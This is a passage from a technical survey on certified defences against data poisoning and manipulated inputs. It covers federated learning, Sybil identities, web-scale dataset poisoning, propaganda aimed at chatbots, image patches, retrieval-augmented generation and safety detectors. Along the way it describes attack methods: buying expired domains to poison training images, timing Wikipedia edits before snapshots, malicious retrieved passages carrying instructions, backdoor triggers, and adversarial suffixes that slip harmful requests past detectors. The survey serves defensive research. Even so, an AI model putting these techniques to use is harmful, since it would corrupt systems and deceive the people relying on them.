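Cao and colleagues tested this on MNIST by dividing the training images evenly among 1,000 simulated clients in 500 groups. With 100 malicious clients, they could guarantee 81% accuracy whatever those clients did. For a single shared model trained by ordinary averaging, just one malicious client reduced the guaranteed accuracy to zero, because that client could send an update large enough to determine the result.

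The 100 clients held about 6,000 images, or 10% of the training set. When Levine and Feizi counted individual images, their median certified count on MNIST was about 500. The client-based certificate covers far more poisoned images because they all fall in at most 100 of the 500 groups. The certificate wouldn't apply if the attacker could spread the same 6,000 images over every group.

The proof doesn't require honest clients to have similar data, but the votes are closer when their data differ. When Cao and colleagues gave clients uneven mixtures of digits, the guaranteed accuracy with 100 malicious clients peaked at 74%. They could reach 73% with no more work for clients than ordinary training, but the server then had to store and run 500 models.

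They also tried random groups, in which malicious clients sometimes share a group and so affect a smaller share of the groups. With 1,000 clients in random pairs, 100 malicious clients affect about 19% of all possible pairs, compared with up to 20% when the pairs are fixed. But the server can train only a sample of the possible groups, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong. In tests with only 15 or 20 groups, this version couldn't certify any answer against even one malicious client.

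### What grouping adds to learning theory

Grouping data by source also allows stronger accuracy guarantees. If an attacker controls 20% of the examples in a single pool, the Kearns and Li limit means that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of 25% or less for every distribution of honest data, however large the pool is.

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, showed that this barrier disappears when the attacker controls 20% of the sources instead. For any fixed α below one half, the error can approach the best achievable level as each source supplies more data. Their method filters the sources before training:

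1. For each pair of sources, find the largest difference between the error rates that any single candidate rule would have on them.
2. Trust a source if this difference is below a threshold for at least half of the other sources.
3. Train on all the data from the trusted sources.

Since fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, every trusted source must be close to at least one honest source. A corrupt source can therefore pass only if its data would have little effect on any rule's error rate. Honest sources pass because they draw from the same distribution and so resemble each other once they have enough data.

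Suppose 20 shops each supply 10,000 reviews, and an attacker controls four of them. As in the earlier example, 1% of honest reviews say "the lid clicks", and all of those report a fault. The 16 honest shops supply 1,600 such reviews in total. To create a tie in the pooled data, the attacker would put 400 reviews with the same phrase and the opposite label in each corrupt shop.

Because of this phrase, a rule that treats a clicking lid as a fault would then be wrong on 4% of reviews from the corrupt shops and on none from the honest ones. If honest shops differ by at most one percentage point, a one-point threshold excludes the corrupt shops. To get past it, the attacker would have to cut the fakes to about 100 per shop, and the honest reviews would then outnumber them 1,600 to 400.

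The filter works much worse with 100 reviews per shop. The attacker needs only four fakes in each corrupt shop to create a tie, and honest shops can easily differ by four percentage points by chance.

For common types of model, Konstantinov and colleagues' bound on the extra error, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, is

1/√(Hm) + α/√m,

where H is the number of honest sources and m is the number of examples from each. With 16 honest shops, 10,000 reviews per shop and α = 20%, this is 0.0025 + 0.002, or 0.0045. The corresponding figure for an honest shop that trains on its own reviews alone is 1/√m, or 0.01. The shop would therefore benefit from sharing data even with four malicious partners.

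Adding more sources reduces only the first term. Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that, for any learning method, there is a distribution of honest data on which an attacker has more than a 1-in-20 chance of causing an error above α/(8m). If 20% of accounts are corrupt and each account posts two reviews, that threshold is 1.25%, whether there are a thousand accounts or a million. The threshold rises as the number of reviews per account falls, which is a problem for a retailer whose customers each write only one or two.

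The improvement depends on using the source labels. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that if a learner merges all the data first, the same attacker can cause an error above α/(8(1 − α)) with a similar probability. For α = 20%, this bound is about 3%, and it doesn't fall as the sources supply more data.

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, found a similar advantage for estimating frequencies. Suppose each source tests k kettles and reports how many are faulty. If the operator pools the results, an attacker who controls a share α of the sources can shift the estimated fault rate by an amount proportional to α. Their algorithm reduces this error to the order of α/√k. They also proved that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited sources.

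Honest batches limit what the attacker can report without standing out. If 20% of kettles are faulty, an honest batch of 100 will usually contain between 12 and 28 faulty ones. A corrupt source that reported 100 would be obvious, but one that reported 28 could pass as honest, and its report would be only eight percentage points too high instead of 80. The percentage of faulty kettles varies less in larger batches, so the attacker has to stay closer to the true rate to avoid standing out.

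Both results require honest sources to resemble each other. Konstantinov and colleagues assume that all honest data comes from one distribution. Qiao and Valiant allow honest sources to differ slightly, but this adds an error that more data can't remove, and their proof covers only values of α below 1/900. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) explains that some difference is normal in crowdsourcing, where each user supplies a small batch, because honest users vary.

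A shop in an area with hard water might receive far more genuine complaints about limescale than other shops. A strict filter would exclude that shop's data, but a looser one would let more manipulated data through. Konstantinov and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when honest sources have different kinds of inputs, a robust learner can find a good model for each source but not a single good model for all of them.

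Their filter is also poorly suited to large neural networks, because a network flexible enough to memorise one source's labels and get another's wrong would make any two sources seem far apart, even if both were honest.

### One attacker with many identities

All these guarantees can fail if one person can pose as many sources. Douceur called this a Sybil attack, and argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that large networks can't realistically prevent it without a central authority to vouch for identities.

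A network without such an authority can test newcomers directly, for instance by making each one solve a computing puzzle or store a large file. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. If that participant is an old phone, an attacker with 1,000 times its resources can pose as 1,000 phones. If the tests happen at different times, as they would at a shop that accepts new accounts every day, even this limit disappears, because the attacker can reuse the same machine for each new identity.

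The network could instead let existing members vouch for new ones. If each new member needs ten others to vouch for it, an attacker who obtains ten identities can use them to approve any number of others. Even an attacker with the resources for only one identity can get many accepted if members don't coordinate their checks. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten and get 100 identities accepted.

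Douceur's calculation applies directly to source-level certificates. If a system tolerates a share φ of corrupt identities and each attacker can create g of them, it tolerates only a share φ/g of corrupt participants. The MNIST certificate covers 100 malicious clients out of 1,000, which is only five attackers if each can run 20 clients. Cao and colleagues themselves warn that a powerful computer could simulate many fake smartphones. Permanent user IDs stop a client from changing groups but not from registering again under a new ID.

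Some defences look for Sybils by checking for similar updates, since one attacker's clients may send nearly identical ones. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested one such defence, FoolsGold, on simulated hospitals. When each Sybil added its own random noise, the Sybils' updates became less alike than those of the honest hospitals, which shared the same clinical patterns. FoolsGold then reduced the honest hospitals' influence instead. Robust methods of combining updates withstood this attack while Sybils were a minority, but failed in tests with 50% or 60% Sybils.

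The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes limits on how many new clients can join in each round of training. An attacker who adds a few clients per round can still eventually control more than the number that the guarantee covers. The limit allows more time to investigate, but honest new clients have to compete with the attacker's for the same places.

### Vetted suppliers and identity checks

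According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks. It requires an authority that gives each participant exactly one identity, and the survey points out that Douceur offered no method for ensuring this.

A company that buys data from 30 contracted suppliers comes close. An attacker can't add a supplier without the company's agreement, so the remaining danger is that existing suppliers become corrupt, which a source-level certificate covers. But the suppliers also have to be independent. If five of them scrape the same website, whoever hacks that site controls five votes.

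Operators may also depend on an authority without realising it. Douceur's example is a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses. This worked only because a central organisation controlled how addresses were allocated, and a proposed privacy feature would have removed much of that control. A developer who counts web domains likewise depends on the domain registration system, which lets anyone own several.

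Identity checks can stop one person from opening 100 review accounts, but a seller can still pay 100 real people to post reviews. The certified count would then be correct as a count of people. The number of people the seller can recruit depends on how much each person charges.

### Putting the budget in money

An operator can convert a certified number of corrupt accounts into a minimum cost of attack. If an answer is certified to stay the same with up to nine corrupt accounts, and each new account costs the attacker at least $30, then changing the answer takes at least ten accounts and costs at least $300. The retailer might impose that cost by accepting reviews only from customers who have bought a $30 kettle.

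The real cost could be much lower, because a seller who buys their own kettles gets most of the money back. If the marketplace keeps a 15% commission and other costs are negligible, ten purchases cost the seller $45. The guarantee would deter few sellers if a recommendation brought in thousands of dollars in sales.

Researchers have also used costs to define robustness at run time. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) replaces the limit on distance with a limit on what the attacker spends. With B for the budget and c(x, x′) for the cost of turning input x into x′, the corresponding guarantee is

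F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with c(x, x′) ≤ B.

The cost doesn't have to behave like a distance. For example, raising a value can cost more than lowering it. An attacker trying to evade a fraud detector might be able to rewrite an account's description for almost nothing, but might have to buy an account to get one with five years of history. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) accounts for this kind of difference when training decision-tree models by estimating how much each feature costs to change.

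These definitions still start from an existing input x, which makes sense for a fraudster disguising an account they already have. A page written from scratch has no original, so an operator could instead estimate the full cost of publishing it. The guarantee would then depend on prices that can quickly go out of date, and the estimate could be far too high for someone who already owns 100 websites and pays almost nothing to publish on them.

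### The price of part of a web dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out real prices for an attack mentioned earlier, in which the attacker buys expired domains that a published image dataset links to. The attacker can then replace the images that developers will download from those domains. The captions stay the same because they are part of the published dataset.

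For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. Carlini and colleagues also calculated what $1,000 would buy:

| Dataset | Images listed | Minimum share available for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 0.10% | 750,000 |
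| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. The COYO-700M figure comes from the day of its release. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some registrations to lapse.

To test whether this much control was enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The researchers also searched for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

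Buying domains also defeats some vetting, because the dataset's curators have already accepted the sites. Several sites that once had different owners may then all belong to the attacker. A certificate that counts domains covers this attack only if the attacker buys no more domains than the certified number.

### What a hash check guarantees

As a remedy, Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a cryptographic hash of each image along with its address. Finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. A developer who downloads the image recalculates the hash and discards the file if it doesn't match the published one.

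The check guarantees that developers train on the same files the curator saw. In this limited sense, it supplies the clean reference that attacker-written data usually lacks. It doesn't show that those files were free of misleading content. If a seller publishes a misleading product photograph before the curator collects it, the photograph still gets a valid hash. The guarantee holds only if the curator is honest, nobody has altered the list of hashes, and the download software checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that most of the popular download scripts didn't check them.

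Hash checks also reject harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Websites had changed the others, and resizing or recompressing an image is enough to change its hash. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets added hashes. Hashes don't help with Wikipedia, because the curator's own copy may already contain the attack. Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots of its articles, and an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when a given page will be copied. A false edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if editors soon remove it from the live site. This is how Carlini and colleagues reached the estimate, mentioned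 earlier, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia.

They suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors before release. On English Wikipedia, this would catch about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. Alternatively, copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them, if vandalism took an average of 2.5 hours to detect and attackers didn't use extra accounts to put their edits back.

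Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, has no trusted original version and no curator who could spot malicious pages. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept a caption for an image only if it appears on many different websites. But an attacker could publish the same caption on many sites, which is a Sybil attack.

### Publishing campaigns in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented case of publishing at this scale is the Pravda network, the pro-Kremlin sites that appeared in Wikipedia's links. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network's roughly 150 sites republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* quotes research by the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, which counted 182 domains and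 subdomains. They published about 20,000 articles every 48 hours, and the network could automatically translate an article and share it across dozens of sites.

A system that counts each domain as a separate source would count this network more than a hundred times. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's main target was probably AI systems, not human readers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes finding some of the network's material in Common Crawl, a common source of training data, along with signs that language models had learned from it.

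Estimates of the effect on chatbots vary widely. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. According to Pulse-Z, four academics ran their own test and got false claims only 5% of the time. In their test, 8% of answers referred to Pravda sites, mostly to debunk them.

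The largest of these tests supports the lower estimates. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, asked five models 6,000 questions about Ukraine and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda.

Openly identified sources may be a bigger problem than fake identities. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, compared with 4.0% of Latvian ones. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations. Most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions, which would have passed an identity check.

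Other publishers make their sites look independent. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study by the think tank Demos of 3,000 AI answers concerning claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them. Demos warned that propagandists were placing false material on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find.

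The danger is greatest on subjects that few honest sources cover. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked two models about such subjects, and both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. GDI chose topics where it expected the models to do badly, so this figure doesn't contradict Greene and Shapiro's.

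A limit on α across the whole web can be misleading. Even if 99% of all websites are honest, one dishonest network may have published nearly every page about a particular village or minor official. If Konstantinov and colleagues' filter were applied to those pages alone, it would keep the network's sites because their content matches, and it could reject the one honest site whose content differs.

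## Limiting which part of an input the attacker writes

At run time, an attacker often controls only part of an input. For example, a sticker covers a corner of a road sign, a fraudster fills in some fields of a form while a bank fills in the others, or a seller's page is one of ten search results. A certificate can cover such cases by holding for anything the attacker puts in the controlled part, provided that part contains at most a stated number of pixels, features, tokens or passages. The untouched parts then serve as a clean reference, which doesn't exist when the attacker writes a whole page from scratch.

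Limiting the attacker to one part of the input is very different from limiting them to a small change spread over the whole input. In a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a square of 32 × 32 pixels is about 2% of the image. Turning that square from black to white is a change of about 55 in ℓ2 distance, far beyond the certified radii of 0.5 to 2 described earlier. A certificate for a 2% square covers that change, but it does not cover the earlier example of brightening every pixel by one step.

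### Masking a patch in an image

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certifies image classifiers against an attacker who controls one square patch anywhere in the image. The method blanks out parts of the image with square masks and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The masks must overlap enough that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. For a patch 32 pixels wide, a grid of 36 masks works if each mask is 64 pixels wide and neighbouring masks start at most 33 pixels apart.

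The defence has four steps:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks in turn. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority answer. Leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks as a second mask.
3. If every second mask leaves the minority answer unchanged, return that answer.
4. If no minority answer passes this test, return the most common answer from step 1.

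Suppose the classifier gets the clean image right under every possible pair of masks. Then no patch of the assumed size can make the defence return a wrong answer:

- Step 1 can't return a wrong answer. At least one mask hides the whole patch, and the classifier then sees the clean image with one mask on it, which it gets right. The answers therefore can't all be wrong.
- Step 3 can't either. Whatever the first mask covers, one of the second masks hides the patch and produces a correct answer, so a wrong answer never passes.
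- Step 4 could return a wrong answer only if the correct one were in the minority. But the mask that hides the patch gives the correct answer, and adding a second mask never changes it, so step 3 would already have returned it.

The argument doesn't depend on what the patch contains. To certify an image, the operator checks the classifier on all 666 versions of the clean image with one or two masks. This check requires the clean image and its true label, so Xiang and colleagues use it to measure accuracy on a test set and don't offer a guarantee for individual images after deployment.

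On ImageNet, their best model classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same kind of model without the defence. It was certifiably correct on 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. The best earlier method had a clean accuracy of 54.6% and a certified accuracy of 26.0%. Their model's certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and to 20.5% for one that filled a quarter of the image. Four years later, *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, still treated it as the best certified patch defence for single-label images.

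Certified accuracy depends on the shape and number of patches as well as their total area. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, it was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area and 45.8% against two such squares. The operator also has to choose a maximum patch size in advance. Choosing too large a size lowers certified accuracy gradually, but the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker's patch exceeds the chosen size, because with the masks described above, a patch only one pixel too wide could stick out from under every mask.

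### Features changed in training and at run time

An attacker may also control scattered features, such as three fields in an order form. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) adapts randomized smoothing to this case. Its method keeps each feature with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a random value, instead of adding a little noise to every feature. The certificate then depends on how many features the attacker changes, regardless of how much each one changes.

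Suppose an order form has only yes-or-no fields, and the noise flips each field 20% of the time. The classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of one order "genuine". If an attacker flips one field in that order, the share of noisy copies showing the field's original value falls from 80% to 20%.

The proof assumes the worst classifier consistent with the known 90%. That classifier returns "genuine" for every copy with the original value, which accounts for 80 of the 90 percentage points. The attack reduces those 80 points to 20. The other 10 points come from copies with the flipped value, which become four times as common and so contribute 40. The total is 60%, so "genuine" still has a majority. For two flipped fields, the same calculation gives 30%, so the certificate covers only one flipped field.

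Zayd Hammoudeh and Daniel Lowd's feature partition aggregation covers features that an attacker has changed in the training data, at run time or both. It applies the vote theorem for training examples to the columns of a table instead of the rows. Suppose a retailer records 100 features for each past order, splits the features into 25 groups of four, and trains one model per group on all the orders, using only that group's features. If the models vote 18 to 7 that a new order is genuine, the certified count is five, because five changed features can switch at most five votes, which would still leave a 13 to 12 majority.

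The attacker can rewrite those five features in every past order and in the new one. A certificate that counts corrupted training examples would count the whole dataset as corrupted. The retailer could also group the features by supplier, so that the certificate counts corrupt suppliers.

A model with four features may not be very accurate, and the proof fails if anything the attacker controls reaches every group. An attacker who can change labels can influence every model, because they all learn from the same labels, and so can an attacker who adds complete fake orders. A feature that the retailer calculates from several others can also carry a change from one group into another.

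Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, certify both stages in a different way. Their attacker can modify up to r training examples, changing no more than s features or labels in each, and can also change up to s features of the run-time input. With A(D, x) for the answer to input x after training on dataset D, the guarantee is

A(D′, x′) = A(D, x) for every such altered dataset D′ and input x′.

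BagFlip gives a stronger guarantee against backdoors than the partition vote described earlier, which guarantees only that clean models would have given the same answer to the input with the trigger in it. BagFlip guarantees that the answer matches the one a clean model would give to the input without the trigger. For example, a malware author might add an odd line of code to harmless programs in the training set and then add the same line to a piece of malware. If the certificate covers both changes, the malware gets the same answer as it would have without them.

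To produce the guarantee, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly draw a random sample of the training examples, randomly change some features in the sample and in the run-time input, train a model and record its prediction. Sampling limits how often a poisoned example appears, and the random changes partly hide the trigger. The proof finds the worst case as in the order-form example. The guarantee holds only if the attacker changes at most s features of each example, so it doesn't cover a seller who writes whole reviews unless s is as large as the review.

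### Answering from each retrieved passage alone

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. Usually the model reads all the passages together, so a single malicious one can affect the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. The attacker can write anything in a limited number of passages, can place them anywhere in the ranking and knows exactly how the defence works.

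Suppose a customer asks the shopping assistant which of two kettles is quieter, and the assistant finds ten pages. The model answers "A" from pages 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and "B" from pages 3 and 6. It finds no answer in pages 9 and 10, so A wins by six votes to two.

A seller of kettle B who gets new pages into the top ten pushes out the lowest-ranked ones:

| Malicious pages added | Pages pushed out | Votes for A | Votes for B |
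|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 9, 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 8, 9, 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 4 | 6 |

A therefore still wins if the seller adds two pages, whatever they contain. If the seller could instead hack existing pages, rewriting two that favoured A would produce a 4–4 tie, so the certificate has to specify which kind of attack it covers.

Voting works when there is a fixed list of options. With free text, "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer but would be counted as different votes. Xiang and colleagues therefore extract the keywords from each separate answer and count how many answers contain each one. They discard the rare keywords, then ask the model to answer the question from the rest without showing it the passages again.

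Suppose one of ten passages is malicious, and a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept. Among the nine honest answers, "kettle A" appears in seven, "steel" in three and "kettle B" in one. The attacker can't remove "kettle A" or "steel", and can't add "kettle C", which would appear only once, so the attacker controls only whether "kettle B" is kept. The certifier runs the model on both possible keyword lists, and if the model answers correctly both times, no malicious passage can cause an error.

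With two malicious passages, the attacker could mention "kettle C" in both, and the keyword would be kept. To prevent this, the operator would have to raise the threshold to three, which would also remove more of the honest keywords. The number of keyword lists to check doubles with each keyword the attacker can influence, and Xiang and colleagues count a question as uncertified if there are more than 15 such keywords.

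Another version, for longer answers, adds up the model's probabilities for the next word across all the passages. One passage can add at most 1 to any word's total. If the leading word is ahead by more than the number of malicious passages, those passages can't change which word leads.

The table gives their results for Llama 2, a small open model, with ten passages from Google Search. They used voting for the multiple-choice questions and keywords for the rest. Certified accuracy assumes one malicious passage.

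| Task | Ordinary accuracy, no defence | Ordinary accuracy, RobustRAG | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The defence hardly reduced ordinary accuracy on the questions, but it made the biographies noticeably worse. Certified accuracy on short answers was about half of ordinary accuracy. In speed tests with another small model, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval. As with the patch certificate, these figures come from clean test passages with known answers.

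Reading passages separately can even improve accuracy. In *To Isolate or to Score?*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) found that it raised one small model's accuracy on a set of trivia questions from 29.8% to 79.6%, because the model had trouble reading several documents at once. Models that already handled several documents well didn't benefit.

### When most of the results are malicious

No way of combining answers can help if malicious passages outnumber the useful honest ones and the system has no other information to use. RobustRAG's certified accuracy fell to zero when the attacker controlled five of the ten passages. It can fail with fewer, because many honest passages don't answer the question. If only one honest page mentions how loud a kettle is, two malicious pages can outvote it, even if the other seven results are honest. This is most likely on subjects that few honest sources cover.

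Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a version of the keyword defence on a model given the top five passages. They counted how often its responses endorsed the attacker's answer on 100 questions from each of two datasets. One was HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from two articles.

| Dataset | One malicious passage, no defence | One malicious passage, keyword defence | Five malicious passages, keyword defence |
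|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 42 | 20 | 47 |
| HotpotQA | 35 | 34 | 58 |

The certificates cover only the questions that pass the certifier's test, so these results don't contradict them. The results do show that the other questions may get little protection, especially when only five passages vote. TrustRAG, a defence with no such certificate, did better in the same experiment, with 7 endorsements on Natural Questions and 11 on HotpotQA for one malicious passage. It relies partly on what the model already knows, so it may not help with a new kettle or a recent event.

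### Questions that need several passages

A customer might ask for the quietest kettle from the company that offers a five-year guarantee. If one page names the company and another lists noise levels, a model that reads each page alone can't answer. Xiang and colleagues left such questions for later work and suggested splitting them into simpler ones. The assistant could first ask which company offers the guarantee and then which of its kettles is quietest, but each answer would need its own certificate, since a wrong company in the first answer would make the second useless.

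They also let the model read passages in small groups. This helps only if the relevant passages end up in the same group, and it leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of three give four votes, so an attacker who rewrites one passage in each of two groups could turn even a unanimous vote into a tie.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) filters the retrieved passages before the model reads the remaining ones together. The model first answers from each passage separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The method then keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets tie for largest, it keeps the one with higher-ranked passages, assuming that attackers find it harder to reach the top of the search results.

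This preserves more information than keywords do. With GPT-4o mini and ten passages, ReliabilityRAG scored 80.1 for biographies without an attack, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG and 81 for ordinary retrieval. When the lowest-ranked passage contained a malicious instruction, it scored 79, while ordinary retrieval fell to 9.8. These scores are for particular attacks, so they aren't certified.

The proof requires stronger assumptions than RobustRAG's. The attacker can control at most a fifth of the passages, and the contradiction detector's error rates have to stay below certain limits. With eight honest passages and two malicious ones, the detector can report false contradictions between honest answers up to about 6% of the time and miss up to about 14% of the contradictions between honest and malicious ones. Even when these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of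 keeping a malicious passage becomes very small as the number of passages grows, and it doesn't give a figure for ten passages.

An attacker could also try to write a page that produces an honest answer when the model reads it alone but contains an instruction that takes effect when other pages are present. Such a page would create no contradiction to detect. The theorem excludes this attack by assumption, whereas RobustRAG blocks it because the model never reads passages from different groups together.

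Two methods from 2026 compare passages as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning:

- Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, form many small subsets of the passages and choose one that is close to more than half of the others. Their guarantee requires most subsets to be free of malicious passages. With ten passages in pairs, 28 of the 45 pairs are clean if two passages are malicious, but only 21 are clean if three are. The theorem limits how far the combined embedding can move, and a model might still change its answer within that limit.
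- Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, prove that their filter can remove every malicious passage if most passages are honest and the malicious ones are far enough from them in the embedding space. They acknowledge that some false documents may not meet this condition.

Unlike RobustRAG's proof, RAGSentinel's therefore needs a distance assumption about text that the attacker writes. This makes RAGSentinel's guarantee weaker in an untrusted data zone, though its filter may work well against current attacks.

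### Changed, inserted and deleted words

An attacker may control only a few words of a text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies safety detectors, which decide whether a request to a language model is harmful. An attacker might add a string of odd tokens to a harmful request so that the detector lets it through.

Chen and colleagues smooth the detector by running it on many copies of the request, each with some tokens randomly masked or replaced. They find the worst case by solving a knapsack problem, which involves choosing which items to pack within a weight limit. Each noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability before the attack and whose value depends on its probability afterwards. The solution is the detector that loses the most accuracy under attack, of all detectors that fit the known results. This extends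 the reasoning in the order-form example to any kind of random noise.

On a standard set of harmful requests, a detector based on GPT-4o was certified against an average of 2.02 changed tokens, or 6.41 tokens added at the end. These guarantees are small, since 6.41 tokens is only a few words.

A much larger guarantee wouldn't always be desirable. Chen and colleagues point out that adding "do not answer this question" can make a harmful request harmless, so a detector that ignored every 20-token suffix would make mistakes. Their strongest attack still failed more than 60% of the time against randomised defences when it used 20-token suffixes, and they take this as a sign that the attack was too weak. The same attack reduced most defences without randomness to almost 0% robustness.

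Defending against insertions in the middle of a text requires a different kind of noise. Adding one word at the start of a 100-token message shifts every later token, so a certificate that compares tokens position by position might count 100 changes. A detector can avoid this by deleting random tokens from copies of the message, classifying each copy, and taking a vote.

Suppose a defense deletes each token with a probability of 90%, and 80% of the shortened copies of a request get the answer "harmful". If an attacker inserts four tokens, all four disappear from about 66% of the copies (0.9⁴). Those copies look exactly like shortened copies of the original, so 80% of them still get the answer "harmful". That is at least 52% of all copies, so "harmful" keeps its majority. With five insertions, the guaranteed share falls to 47%. A similar calculation shows that the answer would stay the same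 if the attacker deleted any eight tokens.

This protection makes the detector less accurate, because it has to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its words. If it kept half of them, the same calculation wouldn't cover even one insertion. Like other smoothing methods, it also needs many runs of the model for each request.

Certificates like these are suitable only when the attacker can alter just a few words of somebody else's message. An attacker who writes a retrieved web page can write hundreds of tokens, so an operator would do better to treat the whole page as a single part that the attacker controls.

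### What keeps the attacker inside the boundary

All these guarantees hold only if something the attacker can't change determines which part of the input the attacker controls. A proof can allow the attacker to write anything in that part, but the operator has to know how large it can be.

| Controlled part | What fixes the boundary | How an attacker could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in an image | The sticker's size and its distance from the camera | Use a larger sticker, or upload an edited image file |
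| Features in a record | Access controls on the other fields | Get permission to edit them, or change a value that feeds several features |
| Retrieved passages | The search ranking and the software that divides pages into passages | Publish on several sites, or write a long page that becomes several passages |
| Tokens in a message | Another person or system writes the rest | Write the whole message |

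The operator partly controls the boundary for retrieved passages. If the software splits a seller's long page into four passages, the seller gets four votes. The retailer can prevent this by putting all the passages from one site in the same group, but a seller who owns several sites would still get several votes.

Ordinary software also has to enforce the separation by running the model once for each group. Putting all the passages in one prompt with labels between them isn't enough, because the model could follow an instruction in one passage that affects how it reads the others. The vote protects only the final answer, so the retailer has to prevent the model from placing an order while it is reading a single page.

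## Guarantees that let the model abstain

All the guarantees so far hold only if the attacker stays within some limit, such as a distance, a number of examples or a share of the sources. A model that is allowed to abstain can have a guarantee with no such limit. The attacker can write any number of inputs with any content, and the model still makes few mistakes because it can refuse to answer.

A selective classifier answers some inputs and refuses others. C. K. Chow studied the idea in 1957 for character recognition. Most later work assumed that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. The run-time check that abstains when it can't certify a radius doesn't need that assumption, but it assumes that the input is close to an untampered original. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that requires neither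 assumption.

### Why the model has to see what it will be asked

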